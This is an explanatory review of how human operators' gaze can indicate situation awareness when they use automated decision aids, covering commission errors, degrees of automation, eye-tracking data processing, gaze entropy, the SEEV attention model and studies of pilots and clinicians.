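# Gaze as an indicator of situation awareness in operators who use automated decision aids

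## What are situation awareness, automated decision aids and gaze?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "situation awareness" to mean knowing what is going on in a task. Pilots, control-room operators, weather forecasters and clinicians have to maintain it while working with automated decision aids, which raise alerts, diagnose faults or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. An aid is sometimes wrong, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the person has also taken in the evidence. Researchers record gaze, meaning where people look and for how long, partly to find out whether they have done so.

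Suppose a cockpit warning panel displays a message that the left engine is on fire and should be shut down. There is no fire, but a sensor has failed. The next panel shows the engine's own readings, such as temperature and oil pressure, which are all normal. These readings are the raw data, the information the pilot can use to check the aid's output independently. They give good reason to doubt the message, but a pilot who relies on the message alone will shut down a healthy engine.

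People sometimes follow an automated aid when it is wrong, which researchers call a commission error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots met icing in flight. Aids that identified whether the ice had formed on the wings or the tailplane led to more correct decisions when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the movements they could feel contradicted it. Manzey's group had also run two studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system and an aid gave them a wrong diagnosis. In one study 21% of participants acted on it, and in the other 75% did. These figures differ too much for either to be a good estimate of how often working pilots would do the same.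 Most of the participants who acted on the wrong diagnosis had not properly checked the readings, though a few had checked them all.

### The three levels

Most researchers start from the definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley proposed in 1988. It has three levels, each of which builds on the one below. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation within a certain space and time. Level 2 is understanding what they mean. Level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future.

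In the cockpit, a pilot has level 1 awareness of the engine after reading the temperature and oil pressure and noticing that they are normal. At level 2, the pilot realises that a burning engine would be unlikely to produce these readings, so the fire message is probably false. At level 3, the pilot foresees that the engine will keep running if left alone, and that shutting it down would mean landing without it. A pilot can fail at any level, by never looking at the readings, by reading them without connecting them to the message, or by working out that the message is false without thinking ahead to the landing.

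Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. A cockpit or control room presents far more information than a person can attend to at once or hold in mind while making sense of it.

Some evidence suggests that the levels of situation awareness are distinct in practice. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes Durso's earlier work with chess players. Understanding of the current position distinguished novices from stronger players, but it took questions about how the game would continue to distinguish intermediate players from masters.

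### Is it one thing, and is it a cause?

Not everyone accepts that "situation awareness" refers to something in the operator's head. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, valued the term as a description because it draws attention to how closely people and their surroundings are coupled, but objected to using it as a cause. An investigator who infers from a crash that the crew had lost situation awareness, and then explains the crash by that loss, is reasoning circularly.

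Twenty years later Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, made the point more strongly. Dekker argued that a "loss of situation awareness" is a judgment made in hindsight about the gap between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now, and that anyone who looks for such a gap will find one. Dekker also worried about the phrase's effects outside the laboratory. References to it appeared in 85% of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996. In one criminal case, the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

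Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators of reliable automation stop checking it enough. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They proposed studying the characteristics of performance and putting less weight on inferred states of mind.

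In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that each concept is falsifiable and distinct from performance, and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiological responses and people's own ratings.

The reply is convincing where somebody measures awareness separately from the outcome it is meant to explain. Accident investigators can rarely do that, so Dekker's complaint about hindsight still applies to them. Experimenters can, and they do not always find that better awareness goes with better performance. Durso and colleagues asked 12 air traffic control instructors about simulated traffic and counted the control actions still left to do when each half-hour scenario ended. Instructors with a better grasp of the future traffic tended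 to have fewer actions left, while those with a better grasp of the present traffic tended to have more. The pattern may not hold up, because the sample was small and the statistical criterion for including a predictor in the analysis was lenient. Still, if the awareness scores had only measured performance under another name, higher scores could not have gone with worse performance.

Gaze recordings capture behaviour, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study. But the dispute over situation awareness returns when researchers use those recordings to infer what a person was aware of.

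### What the aid takes over

Aids differ in how much of the work they do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to any degree, from not at all to fully. In the engine case, a system might bring a changing temperature to the front of the display (acquisition), diagnose a fire (analysis), recommend a shutdown (choice) or cut the fuel itself (action). Researchers say that the degree of automation is higher when a system does more within a stage or extends into later ones.

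Manzey and colleagues compared such degrees of automation with 56 engineering students and the life-support simulation. One group had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, a second had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a third had one that carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the plan. A control group did everything by hand. The aids improved performance and lowered workload to an extent that depended on the degree of automation. Only the students with the most automated aid had trouble going back to manual work, but signs of insufficient checking appeared with all three aids.

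Operators' difficulty in returning to manual work is part of the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who diagnoses a fault by hand has to read the instruments, and learns the system's state by doing so. When an aid supplies the diagnosis, reading the instruments is extra work that changes nothing as long as the aid is right. When the aid then fails, the operator has to take over without being familiar with the system's recent history, and perhaps with skills that have faded.

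Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) could partly take over. After the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness the operators lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought operators most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on information to passively receiving it. A passive operator can still watch the screen throughout but do little with the information on it.

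It is less certain whether more automation always reduces situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their earlier pooled analysis of 18 studies. With higher degrees of automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after the automation failed both declined. The title's "lumberjack effect" refers to this trade-off, by analogy with taller trees falling harder. Hardly any of the 18 studies tested professionals in realistic settings.

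Jamieson and Skraaning (2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*) tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and reported no support for it. On their measure, awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure in the study was in a plant valve, not in the computerised procedures that assisted the operators. They added that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. Both objections are fair, though they come from people defending their own model. They also leave that model without a good test on professionals, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real work settings.

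### Why the eyes move

Only the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, picks up fine detail. It covers a part of the view about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. A pilot may notice a flashing light from the corner of the eye, but has to look directly at the oil pressure gauge to read it. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* that people turn their eyes to bring the fovea onto the part of the scene that is likely to give the most information.

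The eye scans a display by resting on one spot (a fixation) and then jumping to the next (a saccade). *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) gives typical durations of about 180 to 300 milliseconds for a fixation and 10 to 100 milliseconds for a saccade. Vision is largely suppressed during a saccade, so people gather visual detail almost entirely during fixations. An operator makes three or four fixations a second, or about two thousand in ten minutes, and their order shows how the operator searched the display.

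Researchers who infer awareness from fixations must assume that the mind is busy with whatever the eye is fixating. De Winter and colleagues trace this eye-mind hypothesis to Just and Carpenter's 1980 work on reading. The assumption is reasonable because people normally move their eyes to see detail, but it supports conclusions about what people did not read better than conclusions about what they did. A pilot whose eyes never went near the oil pressure gauge almost certainly did not read it, though a colleague may have called out the pressure. A pilot who did look at the gauge may still not have read the number or thought about it, because people sometimes look straight at information without taking it in.

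### How researchers test awareness without the eyes

Testing whether gaze indicates awareness requires comparing gaze with another measure of awareness. Researchers commonly use three tests of awareness, and Durso and colleagues gave all three to their 12 instructors.

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. In this freeze-probe method, the experimenter stops the simulation, hides the display and asks about the situation. The score is the share of correct answers. In Durso's version, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar to answer a question such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?"

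The situation-present assessment method (SPAM) uses similar questions but leaves the display in view and the task running. In Durso's study, controllers took the questions by telephone at their desks, and the measure was how quickly they answered. The reasoning is that a good controller doesn't need to remember every call sign, as long as they know where to find it.

Operators rate themselves in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In Durso's version, controllers marked a point on each of four lines to rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available to meet those demands, their understanding of the situation, and their situation awareness.

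SAGAT measures what a person can recall once the display has gone, and SPAM measures how quickly they find or know the answer. SART records how aware people believe they are, so it is hard to rely on when the concern is a pilot who wrongly feels well informed. SAGAT is the usual measure. When de Winter and colleagues searched Google Scholar in August 2018, its full name returned 1,850 papers, compared with 708 for SART and 367 for SPAM. They also doubt its validity, partly because it depends on memory and interrupts the work. An eye tracker doesn't depend on memory or interrupt the work, and it keeps recording between SAGAT's freezes.

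## How is an eye recording turned into a measure and tested against performance?

An eye tracker records a list of times and gaze positions. Turning that list into a measure, such as "this pilot spent 45% of the approach looking at the main flight display", takes several steps, and researchers' choices at each step can change the result.

*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, shows the whole sequence from eye recording to measure to performance test. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 19 airline first officers in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each officer monitored the instruments while a captain flew. The captain, a member of the research team, made deliberate mistakes, such as asking for the flaps at too high a speed, to see whether the officer would catch them.

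### From camera to fixations

Most trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film its reflection on the cornea. *Measuring Human Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Kovesdi, Rice and colleagues, 2015) describes two types. A remote tracker sits near the display and suits a seated pilot. Tracking glasses suit a control-room operator who walks between panels, but researchers often have to match gaze to the surroundings by hand, which takes a long time when a scenario lasts two hours.

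Calibration comes first. The person looks at a few known points, and the software works out how the image of the eye corresponds to the direction of gaze. Researchers can then check the result with further targets. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, set out three properties to check. Inaccuracy is the angle between where the person really looked and where the tracker placed the gaze. Imprecision is how much the recorded position jitters while the eye is still. Data loss is the share of expected samples that the tracker failed to deliver:

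data loss = (1 − valid samples ÷ (recording time × sampling rate)) × 100%

Kovesdi and colleagues calculate that a tracking error of half a degree amounts to about half a centimetre on a panel 60 centimetres away, but nearly three centimetres at three metres. Control-room operators read the same panel from both distances, so a tracker that can distinguish two neighbouring gauges when the operator is close may be unable to when the operator is farther away. Zaal's group calibrated their system before the study but not for each pilot. They could tell which display a pilot was looking at, but not which part of it, such as the speed scale.

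Their tracker took 60 samples a second, or one every 17 milliseconds. A short saccade can fall between two samples at that rate. The software then has to group samples into fixations. *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols* (Salvucci and Goldberg, 2000) describes the two methods most relevant here.

The velocity method calculates how fast the eye moved between consecutive samples. Samples below a threshold speed belong to a fixation and faster ones to a saccade. The software joins neighbouring fixation samples and stores their centre, start time and duration. Zaal's group set the threshold at 100 degrees per second. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Social Attention Patterns*, a study of adolescents with autism that also sampled 60 times a second, set it at 30. An eye that moves one degree between two such samples is travelling at 60 degrees per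 second, which is classed as a fixation under the first threshold but a saccade under the second.

The dispersion method looks at how tightly samples cluster. It starts with enough consecutive samples to cover a minimum duration, usually 100 to 200 milliseconds, and measures their spread:

D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

If D, the spread of the samples, is within the threshold, typically half a degree to one degree, the software adds samples until D exceeds the threshold, then stores the group as one fixation. If D exceeds the threshold at the start, the software drops the earliest sample and tries again.

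A loose threshold merges neighbouring fixations into one long fixation, while a strict one splits a fixation whenever the signal jitters. This makes fixation counts and durations hard to compare between studies with different settings. Total gaze time in a large area depends less on the threshold, because the merged or split pieces usually lie in the same area.

### Areas of interest and bad recordings

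Next, the researcher defines areas of interest and assigns each fixation to one. Zaal's group used eight, including the primary flight display (which shows speed, altitude and attitude), the navigation display and the windows.

*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin around each area of interest at least as wide as the tracker's inaccuracy. Otherwise the software will assign some fixations to a neighbouring area. A crowded panel may leave no room for such margins, in which case the researcher has to use coarser areas. The paper also suggests rerunning the analysis with slightly different areas, which can expose weak findings that disappear when an area grows by a few millimetres.

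The right size for an area of interest also depends on how crowded the display is. Hooge and colleagues explain that an object is harder to identify in peripheral vision when similar items are close to it. Areas can therefore be larger on a sparse display than on a crowded one.

Some recordings are too poor to use. Zaal's group dropped two of their 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses, because the tracker had lost their gaze for large parts of the session. No recording is complete, since blinks alone can remove up to about 10% of the samples, so researchers need a cut-off for missing data. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, found that only five stated a numerical limit, and ten gave no rule that anyone else could apply. One of the stricter studies excluded trials with more than 40% of the tracking data missing and participants with more than 25% missing overall.

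Poor data can also be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. Niehorster and colleagues note that recordings of infants are noisier than those of older children, so fixations that seem to change with age may only reflect a cleaner signal. The same could happen with operators who wear bifocals, which can interfere with tracking. If senior controllers wear them more often than juniors, a difference in fixation duration between the groups might come from the lenses.

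### The basic measures

The researcher now has a list of fixations, each with an area, a start time and an end time. Researchers calculate the common measures from that list with simple arithmetic.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Percent dwell time | 100 × time in the area ÷ task time |
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area |
| Mean fixation duration | Total fixation time in the area ÷ fixation count |
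| Time to first fixation | Start of the first fixation in the area after an event − time of the event |
| Neglect latency | Current time − end of the last fixation in the area |
| Event-triggered fixation | 1 if the time to first fixation is within a chosen limit, otherwise 0 |

Percent dwell time is calculated in two ways. Zaal's group divided the time spent looking at an area by the full duration of the task segment. *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014), a review of some six decades of research, describes dividing it by the total time spent looking at all the marked areas. If an operator spends 20 seconds of a minute looking at the aid and 10 seconds looking outside the marked areas, the aid's share is 33% by the first method and 40% by the second.

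Fixation count and fixation duration are related, since someone who makes shorter fixations will fit more of them into the same minute. Duration is also hard to interpret, because a long fixation may mean slow reading or close attention. Glaholt reports that expert pilots fixate instruments more briefly than novices do, but also that fixations lengthen on instruments showing critical information during a failure.

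Neglect latency indicates how out of date a person's information may be. Researchers can measure it at a single moment, as in the table, or average the completed gaps between looks, as Zaal's group did. During the final approach, their pilots looked at the primary flight display 45% of the time and looked away for 2.2 seconds on average. The share of time doesn't determine the average gap. An operator who looks at the raw data for 18 seconds of a minute may take one long look and ignore them for the other 42 seconds, or take nine two-second looks about five seconds apart.

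### A worked example

Suppose that in 60 seconds an operator spends 30 seconds looking at the aid, 18 at the raw data and 12 at a map. The shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Stationary entropy sums up in one number how evenly gaze is spread over the areas. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, calculate it from the share pᵢ of each area i:

Hₛ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

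For this operator:

Hₛ = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits

An operator who looked only at the aid would score 0. An even split over three areas would give the maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so this operator's gaze was spread almost evenly.

Suppose that a critical reading in the raw data changes 40 seconds into the minute. Operator A looked at the raw data for the first 18 seconds, then at the map until second 30, and at the aid from then on. Operator B looked at the aid for the first 30 seconds, the map for the next 12 and the raw data for the last 18. Both spent 50% of the minute on the aid, 30% on the raw data and 20% on the map, so both have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Their heatmaps, which colour a display by how much gaze each part received, would look the same too. But only Operator B looked at the raw data after the change, two seconds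 later.

Time to first fixation distinguishes the two operators, as does event-triggered fixation with any limit of two seconds or more. Neglect latency does so only if the researcher measures it at the right time. When the reading changed, Operator A had last looked at the raw data 22 seconds earlier and Operator B had not looked at them at all, so B seemed less informed. By the end of the minute, A's latency had grown to 42 seconds and B's was zero.

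Event-triggered fixation can count routine checks as responses to a change. An operator who checks the raw data every five seconds will always look within ten seconds of a change, whether or not the change drew their attention. Researchers can account for this by measuring how often operators look during similar ten-second periods when nothing changes. They should also set the time limit in advance, because trying several and keeping the one that works best will make gaze seem more informative than it is.

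### Transitions and their entropy

To describe the order of looking, researchers build a transition matrix, a table of how often gaze moves from each area to each other one. The probability that gaze goes to area j after area i is

pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ nᵢₖ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j, and the sum counts all the moves that started in i. Transition entropy then measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

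Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Suppose an operator looks at the aid for five seconds, the raw data for three and the map for two, and repeats this round six times. The shares are again 50%, 30% and 20%, but the transition entropy is 0 because each area is always followed by the same one. If another operator makes visits of the same lengths but leaves each area for either of the other two equally often, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for three areas when only moves between areas count. Transition entropy does not distinguish operators A and B either. Both score 0, since each made only two moves and never left the same area twice.

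Researchers also define stationary entropy in different ways. Cui and colleagues define the pᵢ in both formulas as the observed probability of viewing each area. *Strategic Gaze* (2026), a study of people playing a game, instead calculates the shares that gaze would eventually settle into if it kept following the transition matrix, then divides the entropy by log₂ of the number of areas to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. For the operator who makes six identical rounds, a matrix of moves between areas would give shares of one third each, because every area gets the same number of visits. Before scaling, the stationary entropy would be 1.58 bits instead of 1.49 for the same minute of gaze.

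Entropy also needs a lot of data. Three areas allow six moves between them, but eight areas allow 56, and most of those may never occur in a short task. According to *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, moves that never occur in the data make the estimates unstable.

One remedy is to add a small number to every cell. In *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations*, Gao, Das and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to each cell in their analysis of 40 clinicians treating a virtual cardiac arrest. They called this correction mild, which is accurate for an area with hundreds of transitions. But if one of their seven areas had only three transitions, all to the same place, the correction would cut the estimated probability of that transition from 100% to 54%.

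It is also unclear what high entropy indicates about an operator. Cui's group reanalysed recordings of 39 students who kept a moving target inside a square, answered radio messages and watched gauges with an alarm that was right 70% of the time. When the target became harder to control, stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58 and transition entropy from 0.23 to 0.19. Both rose when radio messages came more often, although this also gave the students more to do. Glaholt found similarly mixed results in cockpit research, where entropy increased with workload in some experiments, while entropy divided by the duration of the sequence decreased in others.

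Gao's group had the same difficulty with a related measure, the rate at which gaze stays in one area from one fixation to the next. The clinicians who ran the defibrillator had the highest rate, which the researchers described as tunnelling. The team leaders' rate on the patient monitor rose from 0.61 to 0.82 as the emergency went on, but the researchers called this an optimised supervisory strategy. Either reading may be right, but the analysis included no separate test of awareness to decide between them.

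### Weighting gaze by importance

None of these measures takes account of whether the person was looking at something that mattered. For nuclear control rooms, Ha and Seong developed the fixation-to-importance ratio, which compares the attention an area receives with how important it is to the task. As Kovesdi and colleagues describe it, the ratio averages one version based on the number of fixations and another based on their duration. If each version divides an area's share of gaze by its share of importance, then

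FIR = ½ × (share of fixations ÷ importance + share of fixation time ÷ importance)

A ratio of 1 means that attention matched importance. Suppose experts judged that the raw data in the worked example deserved 60% of the operator's attention and the aid and map 20% each. If the operator's fixations were all about equally long, the ratios would be 2.5 for the aid, 0.5 for the raw data and 1 for the map. The operator would have looked at the aid far too much and at the raw data half as much as needed, which cannot be inferred from the entropy of 1.49 bits.

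Selective attention effectiveness combines the ratios into one score, and values nearer zero mean a better match. If the score were the average distance of the ratios from 1, it would be (1.5 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

The weights are the measure's weak point because researchers have to choose them and the right ones change during the task. In Zaal's study, the navigation display mattered most when the aircraft was too high to meet an altitude limit, while the speed reading on the primary flight display mattered most when the captain called for flaps. Operators A and B would get the same score if the weights stayed the same for the whole minute. Researchers could separate them by giving the raw data more weight from second 40 onward, but only if they already knew when the critical change happened.

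### Linking gaze to what people know and do

Researchers can compare a gaze measure with SAGAT scores, fault detection or correct decisions. Mumaw and Billman suggest in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that appropriate control actions may be the gold standard, because a pilot who acts correctly has probably noticed and understood the problem. When the pilot does nothing, the cause is less clear, so they recommend also recording what pilots say and asking what they know.

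Researchers can compare gaze with performance across people or across events, and the results can conflict. For example, a novice and an expert might each face ten faults. The novice looks at the evidence for eight and catches four of those eight, but neither of the other two. The expert looks at the evidence for five and catches all five, plus three others that a colleague points out. Across the two people, more looking goes with fewer catches, yet each person caught a larger share of the faults where they looked. An airline choosing whom to train would want the comparison across people, while the designer of a system that warns operators when they have missed something needs the comparison across events.

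Regression lets researchers consider several influences at once:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × gaze + b₂ × expertise + b₃ × workload

b₁ estimates how much the outcome changes with gaze among people of equal expertise under equal workload. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the operator detected a fault, the left-hand side becomes the logarithm of the odds. The equation can adjust only for measured influences, and with usable data from 17 pilots it can't adjust for many.

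Repeated measurements from one person are not independent. If 19 pilots each face four faults, the study has 76 observations from only 19 people. If a pilot's results on different faults correlate at 0.5, those 76 observations estimate an average about as precisely as 30 independent ones would. Researchers who treat all 76 as independent will find too many "significant" effects.

Mixed models deal with this by giving each person a separate baseline. Zaal's group used one to test whether the flight director, a set of steering cues on the primary flight display, holds pilots' gaze on that display, as an airline's instructors expected. Pilots spent less of the approach looking at the display with the cues on (41%) than with them off (49%), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Averaged over both settings, the share was 48% on the approach to Washington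 and 43% on the approach to Las Vegas (p = 0.018). If one group of pilots had flown only the Washington approach and another only the Las Vegas approach, the effect of the route could easily have looked like a difference between the groups.

In the same study, a less obvious flaw in the gaze measure made unsuccessful first officers look attentive. When the captain asked for flaps too early, a good first officer would wait for the aircraft to slow down. The unsuccessful ones moved the lever almost immediately, which ended the period over which the researchers measured gaze. Their neglect latencies therefore came out close to zero, as if they had been checking the displays constantly. Measuring everyone's gaze over the same fixed period would avoid this.

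Zaal's group did not run significance tests when they compared successful and unsuccessful pilots, because they had not predicted any differences and few pilots failed. They were right not to, since comparing dwell time alone, for eight areas in each of four challenges, would have taken 32 tests, and one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Researchers can also check whether the model predicts outcomes for people whose data were not used to build it. They hold out all the data from one operator, train the model on the others, and repeat this for each operator. Holding out random events is not enough, because people may have distinctive gaze patterns. Glaholt cites a 1980 study in which each pilot had a specific scanning pattern. A model trained on part of a pilot's session may therefore identify the pilot in the rest and just predict that pilot's usual success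 rate. Testing by person prevents this, which is particularly important for software meant to estimate awareness in new operators.

### What else could explain the link

Even a link that holds in new people may not mean that looking led to awareness, because expertise can produce both. In a 2001 study that Glaholt reviews, expert pilots fixated more often than novices, so in a mixed group frequent fixations would go with better landings even if they did nothing to improve them. The researchers found that frequent fixations went with good landings among novices and also among experts. That makes expertise a less likely explanation, though differences in ability within each group could still explain the link.

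Workload is harder to rule out because it changes during a task. A difficult minute can make people dwell longer on an instrument and also miss an alarm. Researchers can compare events of similar difficulty or vary the difficulty deliberately.

Time on task affects both the operator and the equipment. Mumaw and Billman note that vigilance can decline within 15 minutes of sustained monitoring. Tracking glasses also slip over time, and recorded gaze drifts from its true position. Niehorster and colleagues point out that changes in pupil size can shift the recorded position too, and pupils respond to light and, in some studies, to workload. Late in a session, an operator may miss more faults while the tracker wrongly records fewer looks at the evidence. Missed faults will then correlate with fewer recorded looks even if the operator's gaze never changed. Varying the order of events between people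 and rechecking the calibration at the end both help with this problem.

Experimenters can get closer to cause and effect by controlling what people can see. In 1996 Fox and colleagues, whose work Glaholt describes, had student pilots and instructors fly a simulator in which each instrument was visible only while the pilot looked at it. Both groups flew worse than they did with all the instruments visible, and the instructors' performance dropped more. They had evidently been taking in information from instruments they were not fixating, so a record of their fixations would have understated what they knew.

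## Which parts of the display do operators look at?

Airline pilots can spend more than half their time looking at a single instrument when they fly by hand, but they look at it for only about an eighth of the time when the autopilot is on. Whether an eighth is too little depends on how much attention pilots should give the instrument. The SEEV model is one way to estimate this. It predicts where people will look from the salience, effort, expectancy and value of each area.

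### The SEEV model

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added the model to MIDAS, NASA software that simulates pilots at work. They estimate the probability of attending to an area of interest as

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters are the four properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the operator.

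Salience (S) is how strongly an event on the display catches the eye. MIDAS scores it from 1 (a change that doesn't increase brightness) to 4 (flashing). A display with no events has no salience.

Effort (EF) is the work of moving the gaze to the area, and it is the only term that makes looking there less likely. MIDAS calculates it as the angle between the area and the current point of gaze, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.

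Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something new to appear in a given part of the display. Modellers use the rate of change as a proxy for it. A pilot in turbulence watches the horizon line closely because it keeps moving. In a steady descent the altimeter also keeps moving, but at a constant rate, so its expectancy is zero.

Value (V) is how much the information in an area matters. The modeller multiplies each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task, then adds up the results.

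Take the engine example again, with one panel for the aid's messages and another for the raw data. The pilot is looking straight ahead. The aid panel is 9 degrees away and the raw data are 45 degrees away, so their effort scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose that responding to messages has an importance of 0.7 and keeping track of the engine 0.3. The aid panel has a relevance of 0.8 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, and the raw data have 0.2 and 0.9. Then

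V(aid) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

V(raw data) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

New messages appear fairly often, while the engine readings seldom change. With every weight set to 1 and nothing flashing, the model gives:

| Panel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 83% |
| Raw data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 17% |

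These scores don't add up to 1, so the last column shows each one divided by their total. If the designer moves the raw data next to the aid, their effort falls to 0.1 and their share rises to 36%. If a message on the aid panel starts to flash, its salience of 4 raises the aid's share to 96% until the pilot has seen the message.

In practice, people don't always notice alerts. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, point out that noticing an alert also depends on the person's task and on what else is on the display. N-SEEV, an extended version of the SEEV model, predicts whether people notice an unexpected event. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested it against pooled results from earlier studies of events that pilots missed.

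Researchers can also leave out salience and effort, on the grounds that an expert's attention should follow only what is likely to change and what matters. In the example, that version gives the aid 63% of attention and the raw data 37%. The raw data's awkward position therefore reduces their share by 20 percentage points when salience and effort are included.

*The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure of Situation Awareness* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) tested the reduced version of the SEEV model on 61 anaesthetists, who each put a mannequin under general anaesthesia. Three specialists set the model's values for four groups of areas: the patient, the monitoring equipment, the paperwork, and the medication and other equipment. Across the five phases of the procedure, the correlation between the predicted shares of gaze and the average observed shares was 0.78.

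That is a good fit, though some of the results were easy to predict. Anaesthetists spent about 60% of their time looking at the paperwork while checking the case history, and over 90% looking at the patient while inserting the breathing tube. Correlation is also a weak check on the size of the predicted shares, because a model that halved every share would correlate just as well. Grundgeiger and colleagues add that including effort did not improve predictions for experts in earlier studies. The 20-point penalty in the example may therefore be too high for an experienced pilot.

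### What changes when the autopilot is on

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four arrivals towards London Heathrow in cloud. The captain and the first officer each flew once with the autopilot on and once with it off, while the other monitored. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival and had usable data from 32 of the 34 pilots.

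The two areas of most interest were the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose is up or down and the wings are level, and the navigation display. Average dwell times were:

| Role and autopilot | Attitude indicator | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, autopilot off | 213 s (57%) | 18 s (5%) |
| Flying, autopilot on | 48 s (13%) | 52 s (14%) |
| Monitoring, autopilot off | 58 s (16%) | 36 s (10%) |
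| Monitoring, autopilot on | 40 s (11%) | 50 s (13%) |

When the autopilot took over, both the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display. The crew's combined time on the attitude indicator fell from 271 seconds to 88. The flying pilot's drop was expected, since a pilot needs the attitude indicator constantly only when flying by hand, but the monitoring pilot did not compensate by looking at it more.

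Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may explain some accidents that investigators have blamed on inadequate monitoring. Both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking at the same places. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. Combined dwell time doesn't show whether both pilots neglected the attitude indicator at the same moment, and the scenarios included no emergency for a crew to miss.

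Jarvis uses SEEV to explain the change. The attitude indicator was just as salient and just as easy to reach with the autopilot on, so its expectancy or value to the pilots must have fallen. Pilots learn from experience that when the autopilot is flying, looking at the attitude indicator rarely reveals anything they need to act on. Jarvis therefore considers it unrealistic of the British regulator to advise pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand. The explanation makes sense, but it infers value from gaze. Grundgeiger's group took the harder approach of setting the values first and then checking the gaze against them.

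Pilots don't always spend less time looking at the attitude indicator when they use more automation. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, a 2022 conference paper, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues had 20 Airbus A320 pilots fly approaches to Toulouse in a full flight simulator with the autopilot off. The pilots flew once with both the flight director and autothrust (which adjusts the engines to hold a set speed), once with only the flight director, and once with neither. The researchers marked out five areas: the window, attitude, speed, engine parameters and deviation from the flight path. They charted the share of looking time for each area and reported which differences were significant, but didn't print the percentages.

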